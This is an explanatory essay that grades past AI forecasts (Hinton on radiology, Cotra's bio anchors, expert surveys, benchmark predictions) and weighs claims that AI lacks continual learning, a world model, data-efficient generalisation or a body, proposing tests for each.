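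Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists. In 2025 US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology, and vacancy rates were also at a record high. In May 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed.

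He was partly right about the images. In 2020, a Google system did better than six radiologists at reading a set of mammograms. But a study that timed radiologists at three Vancouver hospitals found that they spent only about 36% of their working time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as procedures, supervising scans and talking to other doctors. If AI halved the time spent interpreting images, it would free 18% of a radiologist's day. But if cheaper, faster reading led doctors to order 22% more scans, and the other work grew in proportion, the hospital would need just as many radiologists as before.

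Hinton treated one ingredient as the whole job and left out other essential parts, including non-technical ones such as a doctor who takes legal responsibility for the diagnosis. This is the opposite of the error in a prerequisite argument, where the expert wrongly says that a part is essential. In the formula, Hinton's error is like setting *q* to 0 and *h* close to 1.

The Ledger's other misses, like Hinton's, predicted progress too early. The Ledger tracks eleven of the most prominent public predictions about AI and had settled five by September 2026. The one hit was the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. Besides Hinton's, the misses were that AI would write 90% of code, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Predictions chosen for their prominence are not a representative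 sample. A hit-or-miss score also treats a forecast that is a year early the same as one that is fifty years early.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, is easier to score because it makes many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace they had described. They later revised that to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90%. At 75%, progress that the scenario fitted into a year took sixteen months, which is a modest error for a forecast that many people thought absurd.

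### Forecasting from compute

The main alternative to listing missing ingredients is to extrapolate a quantity that has been growing steadily. The best-known attempt is a 2020 report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she said "transformative" meant making economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy would double about every two and a half years instead of every 25.

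She first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system by taking a weighted average of several comparisons with biology, the "anchors". One anchor was the amount of calculation a human brain does, and another was all the calculation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. She then estimated how fast effective compute was growing, meaning the amount of calculation available multiplied by how much better researchers had become at using it. Finally, she worked out when effective compute would reach the amount needed for training. The answer centred on the early 2050s.

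This calculation has no separate term for missing ingredients. The forecaster assumes that researchers will find any new ideas they need at about the rate they found earlier ones, and counts those ideas as algorithmic progress, a steady fall in the compute needed for a given result. That is a bold assumption, but it doesn't require anyone to guess which ideas are missing.

In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander went back over the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks most of the assumptions held up and the date didn't. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, and it actually grew about 10.7 times a year. To see how much that matters, take a system that needs a trillion times as much effective compute as the best model of 2020. At 3.6 times a year it would arrive after about 22 years, and at 10.7 times a year after about 12. (Cotra's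 date was later than this suggests, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow down.)

Nearly all the error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Her main source was a study of how much compute it takes to match AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. That amount had halved every 16 months. She lowered the rate to about 30% a year because researchers could aim directly at AlexNet's score but not at a system nobody had built. The true rate at the frontier was about 200%. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy problem with few improvements left to find, while work at the frontier still had plenty. Cotra had written in the report that algorithmic progress was the part she had researched least.

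Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development, gave 2030 when someone entered the corrected figures. Cotra had also changed her forecast, and *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that this is too lenient on the method. Nematodes, a kind of tiny worm, account for more than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor, which the essay takes as a sign that the estimates were unrealistic. Alexander defends the method by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving the sensible one in the middle. The essay compares this to an economist whose growth forecast looks reasonable only because he gave equal weight to the second coming and an alien landing.

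People also disagree about whether a new ingredient turned up. Yudkowsky had criticised Cotra's report in advance, partly by arguing that some change of method would make the calculation irrelevant. Since 2024, models have gained a lot from reasoning at length before they answer. The essay calls this exactly the sort of thing Yudkowsky had in mind, but Alexander considered it a kink in a trend, too small to explain the error.

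Alexander gives Yudkowsky credit for the form of his argument, which was that either deep learning would pay off early or people would look for something better and find it. Adding possible routes raises the overall probability, unlike adding required stages in a multiple-stage argument. If two independent routes each have a 40% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%.

If transformative AI arrives anywhere near 2030, I think the forecast will have done better than a list of obstacles would have, but nobody can check that yet.

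### Asking the experts

Another approach is to ask many AI researchers for dates and leave the reasoning to them. Katja Grace of AI Impacts did this with 352 researchers in 2016, and the first results looked excellent. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded their forecasts for 32 milestones about seven years later. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, and several forecasts were very close. The researchers expected AI to write a passable high-school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it did so that year.

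Grace asked the same questions in 2022, and nine milestones came earlier than expected and none later. Three of the nine had already happened by the time of the survey. A program had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the median forecast for winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. Others came with ChatGPT, three months after the survey closed, though the experts had expected them to take four to ten years. The experts also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

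Alexander suspects that the 2016 result was largely luck. Many respondents seem to have picked a distance that sounded right, a few years for easy things and decades for hard ones, and then picked much the same distance six years later. The answers also depended on the wording. In 2016 the median date was 2061 for machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for machines that could do every *occupation*, which Grace regarded as the same question. When she surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, the median date for every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey one year before.

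Two of the milestones show how badly experts can misjudge which tasks AI still lacks an ingredient for. The 2016 panel expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021 and to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal by 2066. When Alexander wrote, no robot had met the laundry milestone. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions by August 2026, and proof checkers had confirmed them.

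### How forecasts made since 2022 have done

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all resolved questions, including those on climate and weapons. Neither group beat a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat the trend rule. The institute notes that this was partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

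On four questions about AI, the experts had on average given a 24.6% chance to what actually happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

Shorter-range forecasts by people who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 such people, mostly junior AI professionals.

| What they forecast | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
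|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineering (RE-Bench, where 1 is a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

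Some of the starting values went out of date within weeks, when OpenAI announced o3. The largest miss on a benchmark was in cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's reading of the forecasters' notes, some had reasoned that the tasks looked very hard instead of extending the existing trend. That reasoning is close to a prerequisite argument.

Cotra came third out of the 421. When she scored her own 2025 predictions for Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. In January 2026, her median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would have a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, though the estimate was noisy and ranged from 5 to 66 hours. She then raised her forecast to more than 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated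 AI capabilities again* (2026).

By August she judged that AI was reaching her 2026 milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was far ahead of schedule, while making videos was roughly on schedule. She knew of no AI that had organised a wedding from start to finish, which she had given a 20% chance, and she blamed AI's poor reliability and judgement.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Things the company heads expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. This is consistent with the Ledger's list of misses, because a forecast can miss its date and still be closer than everyone else's.

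This suggests starting from the trend and treating a missing ingredient as a reason to adjust it. But trends can fail too. Language models' scores on ARC, Chollet's set of puzzles, rose from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. Extending that line to December 2024 would have predicted a score under 6%, but o3 scored 75.7% that month. Anyone who had worked out what was missing and noticed that several groups were close to supplying it would have made a far better forecast.

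### Questions to put to a prerequisite claim

Someone who claims that a capability needs X should be able to name a task that systems without X will fail, as Malik did when he pointed Hinton to a particular contest. If they can't, the forecast should stay as it is.

A forecast should specify the level of performance it refers to. Allyn-Feuer counts as successful his 2016 prediction that cars able to drive themselves without a human ready to take over wouldn't be on the market, or close to it, by 2021. Waymo already had a driverless taxi service in one city by then, so whether he was right depends on whether one city counts, which would have been better settled in 2016. A forecaster can often give two probabilities, such as a high one for a working service somewhere and a much lower one for a service as safe as the best.

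The forecaster can check whether anyone has measured performance without X at more than one amount of data or compute. If the gap between systems with and without X stays the same size as data or compute grows, *q* should go up. If the gap is shrinking, the forecaster can try to estimate how much data or compute systems without X would need to catch up.

The yearly chance of finding a way to do without X, *h*, depends on who is trying to avoid it. If a well-funded company has a product that depends on doing without X, 15% may be too low, and if nobody is trying, *h* is close to zero. The chance that X arrives depends on who is trying to supply it. Published papers are a decent guide to both efforts, though laboratories keep some of their work secret. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts, superforecasters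 and members of the public in 2026 which factors would enable or block AGI, so some claims about prerequisites will at least have a date attached.

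## Claims about what AI lacks today

In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, asked researchers whether scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. About three quarters of the 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely.

That is a prerequisite claim on the known-methods reading, but it doesn't name the missing ingredient, and "current approaches" is vague. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only about six months earlier, so one respondent might have counted that kind of training as current while another counted it as new. The answer also gives no date. Chollet had been right that scaling wouldn't solve his puzzles, and the missing ingredient arrived within six months.

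Claims about what AI lacks are more useful to forecasters when they name the missing ingredient. Four ingredients came up repeatedly in 2025 and 2026: learning from experience after release, a model of the physical world, the ability to generalise from little data, and a body.

### Learning on the job

A company normally trains a language model, freezes its weights and releases it, so the weights do not change with use. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this is a huge obstacle to AI that can do whole jobs. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending perhaps a hundred hours building tools that used language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, and no prompt made them improve the way his human editors had.

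His analogy was a saxophone class in which each student leaves after the first mistake and the next one gets only written notes on what went wrong. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work. After six months, for example, an AI video editor would understand his channel as well as a human editor would.

Patel still held this view in August 2026. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he argued that even an endless line of students couldn't write notes good enough for the next one to play well on the first try. This is close to claiming that notes could never, even in principle, let a frozen model do whole jobs as competently as people do. He never denied that frozen models could do many separate tasks.

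The saxophone is a favourable example for Patel because playing one depends on movements that nobody can fully put into words. But much of what a new office worker learns, such as who approves invoices, can easily be written down. Patel himself treats software engineering as an exception because so much of the work is text.

Training a model while people use it is difficult because of catastrophic forgetting. The same weights hold many pieces of knowledge, so changing them to fit a new example can damage the rest. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an overview from early 2026, describes several workarounds. Developers can mix old training data with the new, or freeze the model and train a small set of extra weights on top. They can also leave the weights unchanged and give the model more to read, by fetching documents or by keeping a longer record in its context window, the text it can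 take in at once.

Several models have context windows of one to two million tokens. If an office worker reads and writes about 10,000 tokens an hour, which is a guess, two million tokens would cover 200 hours, or five weeks. Patel's six months would be about 1,000 hours and 10 million tokens, so software would have to summarise or discard most of it. Patel complains that the summary loses what matters. He had watched Claude Code undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the reason for it wasn't in the summary.

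*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such substitutes work. Each of its six tasks is a series of problems that share a hidden pattern. In one, the system answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher when it uses fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

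They run each system with its memory of earlier problems and again without it. The gain is

(reward with memory − reward without) / (highest possible reward − reward without)

Suppose a system uses 9 of its 15 queries without memory and 6 with it, so its reward rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If the highest possible reward is 1, the gain is 0.2 out of a possible 0.6, or 33%. The table shows average gains over all six tasks from the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* in late November 2026.

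| System | How it keeps its experience | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full record in the context window | 24% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | Record, summarised as it grows | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 with Mem0 | Extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | Full record in the context window | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad | Its own notes | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 with ACE | A playbook, updated after each problem | 8% |

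Keeping the full record worked about as well as any more elaborate method. Mem0 gave GPT-5.4 a larger gain than the full record did, but a lower total reward. Asawa and colleagues often saw systems settle on a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback, which is a weakness in a system meant to do an employee's job.

The gap between 24% and human performance is harder to judge. Even a perfect learner has to use queries on the first few questions, so nobody could gain 100%, and Snorkel AI is still working on human scores for comparison. The newest models on the leaderboard, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, are several releases old.

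Newer models seem to use notes better. Anthropic reported that letting Claude Fable 5 keep notes in files improved its play at the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's. The result comes from one game in the company's own test. But if it holds more widely, part of what Patel noticed was poor note-taking, which developers can fix before release.

AI agents have also improved rapidly at paid work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. As far as the companies have disclosed, these gains came from better models, not from models that kept learning after release.

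So frozen models can do a good deal of paid work. But a freelancer also starts a one-off project without context, so the index doesn't measure how much a worker has improved by month six, which is what Patel cares about most. That is probably his best reply to the 41.3%.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with him on a different point in a reply to the 2025 essay. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same. Current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking. If he is right, no ingredient is missing, and forecasters should extrapolate how fast these two differences are shrinking. Another respondent, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave even odds by the end of 2028, reasoning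 that AI would be speeding up AI research by then.

People at the AI companies have been even more optimistic. According to Transformer, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. A reader commenting at the Dwarkesh Podcast quotes Patel as expecting a lab to release something it calls continual learning during 2026, but human-level learning to take another five to ten years. In August, Patel was still discussing continual learning as a future development.

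The most informative test would give a frozen model with notes and a newly hired person the same job for six months. If the model improved about as much as the person, that would be strong evidence against Patel's claim. His claim would gain support if a company sold a model whose weights change with each customer's work, and after six months it clearly outperformed the same model using notes. Either could happen by the end of 2028.

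### Sutton's version

Richard Sutton also wants machines that learn from experience, but he doubts that a language model is the place to start. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that such models learn what a person would say in a given situation, not what will happen next. He argued that they have no goal, so nothing makes one answer right and another wrong.

Patel objected that a model that wins gold at a math olympiad surely has the goal of solving the problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because a machine can calculate the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to discover the consequences of acting in the world.

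Sutton claims that an intelligent system must learn from what happens when it acts. Reinforcement learning already provides some of that, but only before release. He also claims that the learner shouldn't begin with human text, and his evidence for this is mostly the history he told in *The Bitter Lesson*. He speculated that researchers who start with human knowledge lose out because they get locked into it.

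AlphaGo is an awkward case for Sutton because it started from human games and still reached superhuman play before AlphaZero, which didn't use them. Patel similarly said, in a follow-up transcribed in StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast*, that he expected language models to reach AGI first and then build successors closer to what Sutton has in mind.

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, they described two changes they expect to cure catastrophic forgetting. First, each weight would have its own learned speed of change, so most weights would hardly move when a new example arrived. Second, the network would keep adding a few units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the network's initial variety. Javed didn't think anyone could simply add these methods to an existing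 model, since a network has to learn how to learn from the beginning. Sutton hoped for results within a couple of years.

In the same interview, Javed accepted that some products already learn continually in a limited way. The programming tool Cursor updates the weights of its autocomplete model with data from many users at once. He called this inefficient, because one user can't teach the model something specific without competing with everyone else.

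Other researchers are working on smaller updates. *Updating What AI Knows Without Breaking What It Already Knows* (NEC Labs America, 2026) reports that the company's method keeps a language model accurate through 1,000 edits while preserving its general reasoning. Learning a job would require much more than this, but the result is some evidence that developers can reduce forgetting without retraining a model from scratch.

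Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* makes the more basic objection that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it doesn't. Sutton and Javed's best answer is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any mind that every mind has to rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to whichever part of the world it is in. Notes can give a system information about what is different in its new surroundings, but not new concepts.

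Oak Lab's work is a fair test of this. If by the end of 2028 it has a network that learns skills one after another from a single stream of experience, without losing earlier ones, and beats a language model that uses notes, Sutton will look right about the starting point as well as his broader claim. If language models learn continually first, through extra weights or better notes, only the broader claim will have held up.

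### A model of the physical world

LeCun thinks today's AI lacks a world model, which predicts what will happen if the machine takes a given action. A machine with one can simulate several plans before acting. He thinks training language models on more text won't give them a good enough one, but that a different kind of neural network could learn one.

One of his arguments compares amounts of data. As he told Lex Fridman in 2024, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second. That comes to

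16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 10^15 bytes

The largest language models of the time had trained on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, so the child had taken in more than fifty times as much. The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of knowledge. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth also learn how objects behave. LeCun replies that a network needs repetition to learn the signal's structure. The comparison is also less relevant to current models, which train on images as well as text.

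Claude Fable 5, which has no separate world model, finished the game Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots, according to Anthropic, whereas earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools. The player has to keep track of a fairly large map and plan several steps ahead. LeCun's defenders can fairly reply that people have written many guides to Pokémon, and that a game played by pressing buttons on a grid has no friction, weight or spilled liquid.

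Sutton and Javed also want machines to plan with learned models, and said that no system yet does this with abstractions it discovered itself. The condition about abstractions matters because DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, learned to predict the consequences of its moves in chess and Go and planned with those predictions, though only one move at a time.

LeCun's approach has produced some results. In June 2025, Meta released V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. Robots using it succeeded in 65–80% of attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in rooms they hadn't trained in. LeCun has since left Meta to start a company that builds world models. NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a system LeCun helped develop that adjusts while planning,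 for example when an object weighs less than expected. If it works well, it will also supply some of what Patel and Sutton ask for.

The clearest measured weakness is judging whether events in a video are physically possible. In IntPhys 2, a 2025 test from Meta, an object might go behind a screen and never come out the other side when it should have. People scored nearly perfectly, while most models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Models have improved so much since then that someone would have to repeat the test on current models before using the results in a forecast.

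If a language model passed, LeCun could say that it had learned a world model in its weights. Marcus made his claim just as hard to refute by counting learned symbol manipulation as a hybrid. A better test would compare two robots with the same body and the same hours of robot data, one controlled by a language model that also takes in images and the other by the kind of predictor LeCun favours. Each would clear the table after dinner in fifty homes that neither had trained in. A clear win for the predictor would support LeCun, and a tie would suggest that his separate design is not required.

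### Generalising from little data

Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this very fundamental. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it, except that models practise even more. He thought another student who practises for 100 hours and also does well would probably have the better career.

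He didn't name a component that would fix this, so his claim is about the limits of known methods. He thought those methods would keep improving but wouldn't produce a machine that learns as well as a person, which he thought was five to 20 years away.

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel supports this claim by pointing to the many firms that sell AI companies practice environments, where models rehearse using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that people don't need to rehearse every program they might use. Either models will soon learn on the job, which would make the rehearsing pointless, or AGI isn't close. One commenter replied that varied practice may be how a model learns to learn, and that it might be a step towards the on-the-job learning Patel wants.

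Tom Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that models get good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs the practice data doesn't exist. There is plenty of text about negotiating or running a company, but hardly any record of the steps themselves. He compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He gives the example of Claude, which can write convincingly about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Learning more from each example wouldn't help if there are no examples, so he expects broad superhuman ability to come only after companies put AI to work throughout the economy.

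Two tests of research judgement fit Reed's account quite well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used its experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, and efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

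In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

An AI experiment often gives a result within hours that a model can learn from, but it may take years to find out whether a safety proposal was good. If skill at judging experiments carried over to judging proposals, models that beat experts at choosing experiments should do better than chance at choosing proposals.

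However, the test has only 92 pairs. Random guessing would match the experts on 60% or more of them about one time in 25, so even the August score isn't firmly above chance. If people agree with the labels only 77% of the time, some labels are probably debatable, and a model could also score low by consistently applying a standard the experts don't share.

Sutskever's critics can point to ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical person on nearly every level. His defenders can answer that the games give quick feedback and that developers had months to prepare for the format. They can also point to MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 expert-written tasks in building spreadsheet models. Snorkel AI's page lists the best pass rate as 15.8%, although companies have paid to have models practise this skill.

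The reader who replied to Patel also proposed a good test: check whether models that have practised in more environments learn new tasks faster after release, with no further training. A developer could train copies of one model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 environments and count how many attempts each needs to learn a job from a field that none of the environments cover. If the attempts needed fall steadily as the number of environments grows, practice is teaching the models how to learn, and Sutskever's gap may close without a new idea. If they stay flat, he and Reed will both look right. TASTE would also be a useful test, particularly with more pairs, and a model that reached 77% on it without training on similar judgements would be evidence against Reed's view.

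### A body

In 1990 Rodney Brooks argued that an intelligent system's internal representations must be grounded in the physical world, and he built robots on that principle. As a claim about all intelligence, the evidence is against this, because language models without bodies have won olympiad medals and completed freelance projects. The models do seem to depend on bodies indirectly, since people with bodies produced the text and photographs they were trained on, but they don't need bodies of their own for this kind of work.

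Sutton takes squirrels as a guide to intelligence, but he doesn't think AI needs a body. He told Sequoia Capital that a machine that learns from experience could be a robot or could live entirely on the internet, for example as an assistant that gets to know its user. He does require that it act and observe the results.

Physical work requires a body, so the question is what kind. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argued that robots won't become skilful with their hands by learning mainly from video of people, because video leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. He described an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long to light a match, even though she could see normally.

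The experiment shows that people rely on touch, but it doesn't show that every robot must. Javed told Sequoia Capital that some people who lose the sense of where their limbs are can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. So one sense can sometimes take over from another, at least partly and after a lot of practice. Brooks could answer that those patients had been walking all their lives and still needed years to relearn it.

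Brooks's claim is fairly easy to check. A robot hand with cameras and no touch sensors could try to button shirts, plug in cables and find keys at the bottom of a bag in ordinary homes. If it did all of this at close to human speed by the end of 2028, he would be wrong. Finding the keys would be hardest, because they would be hidden from the cameras.
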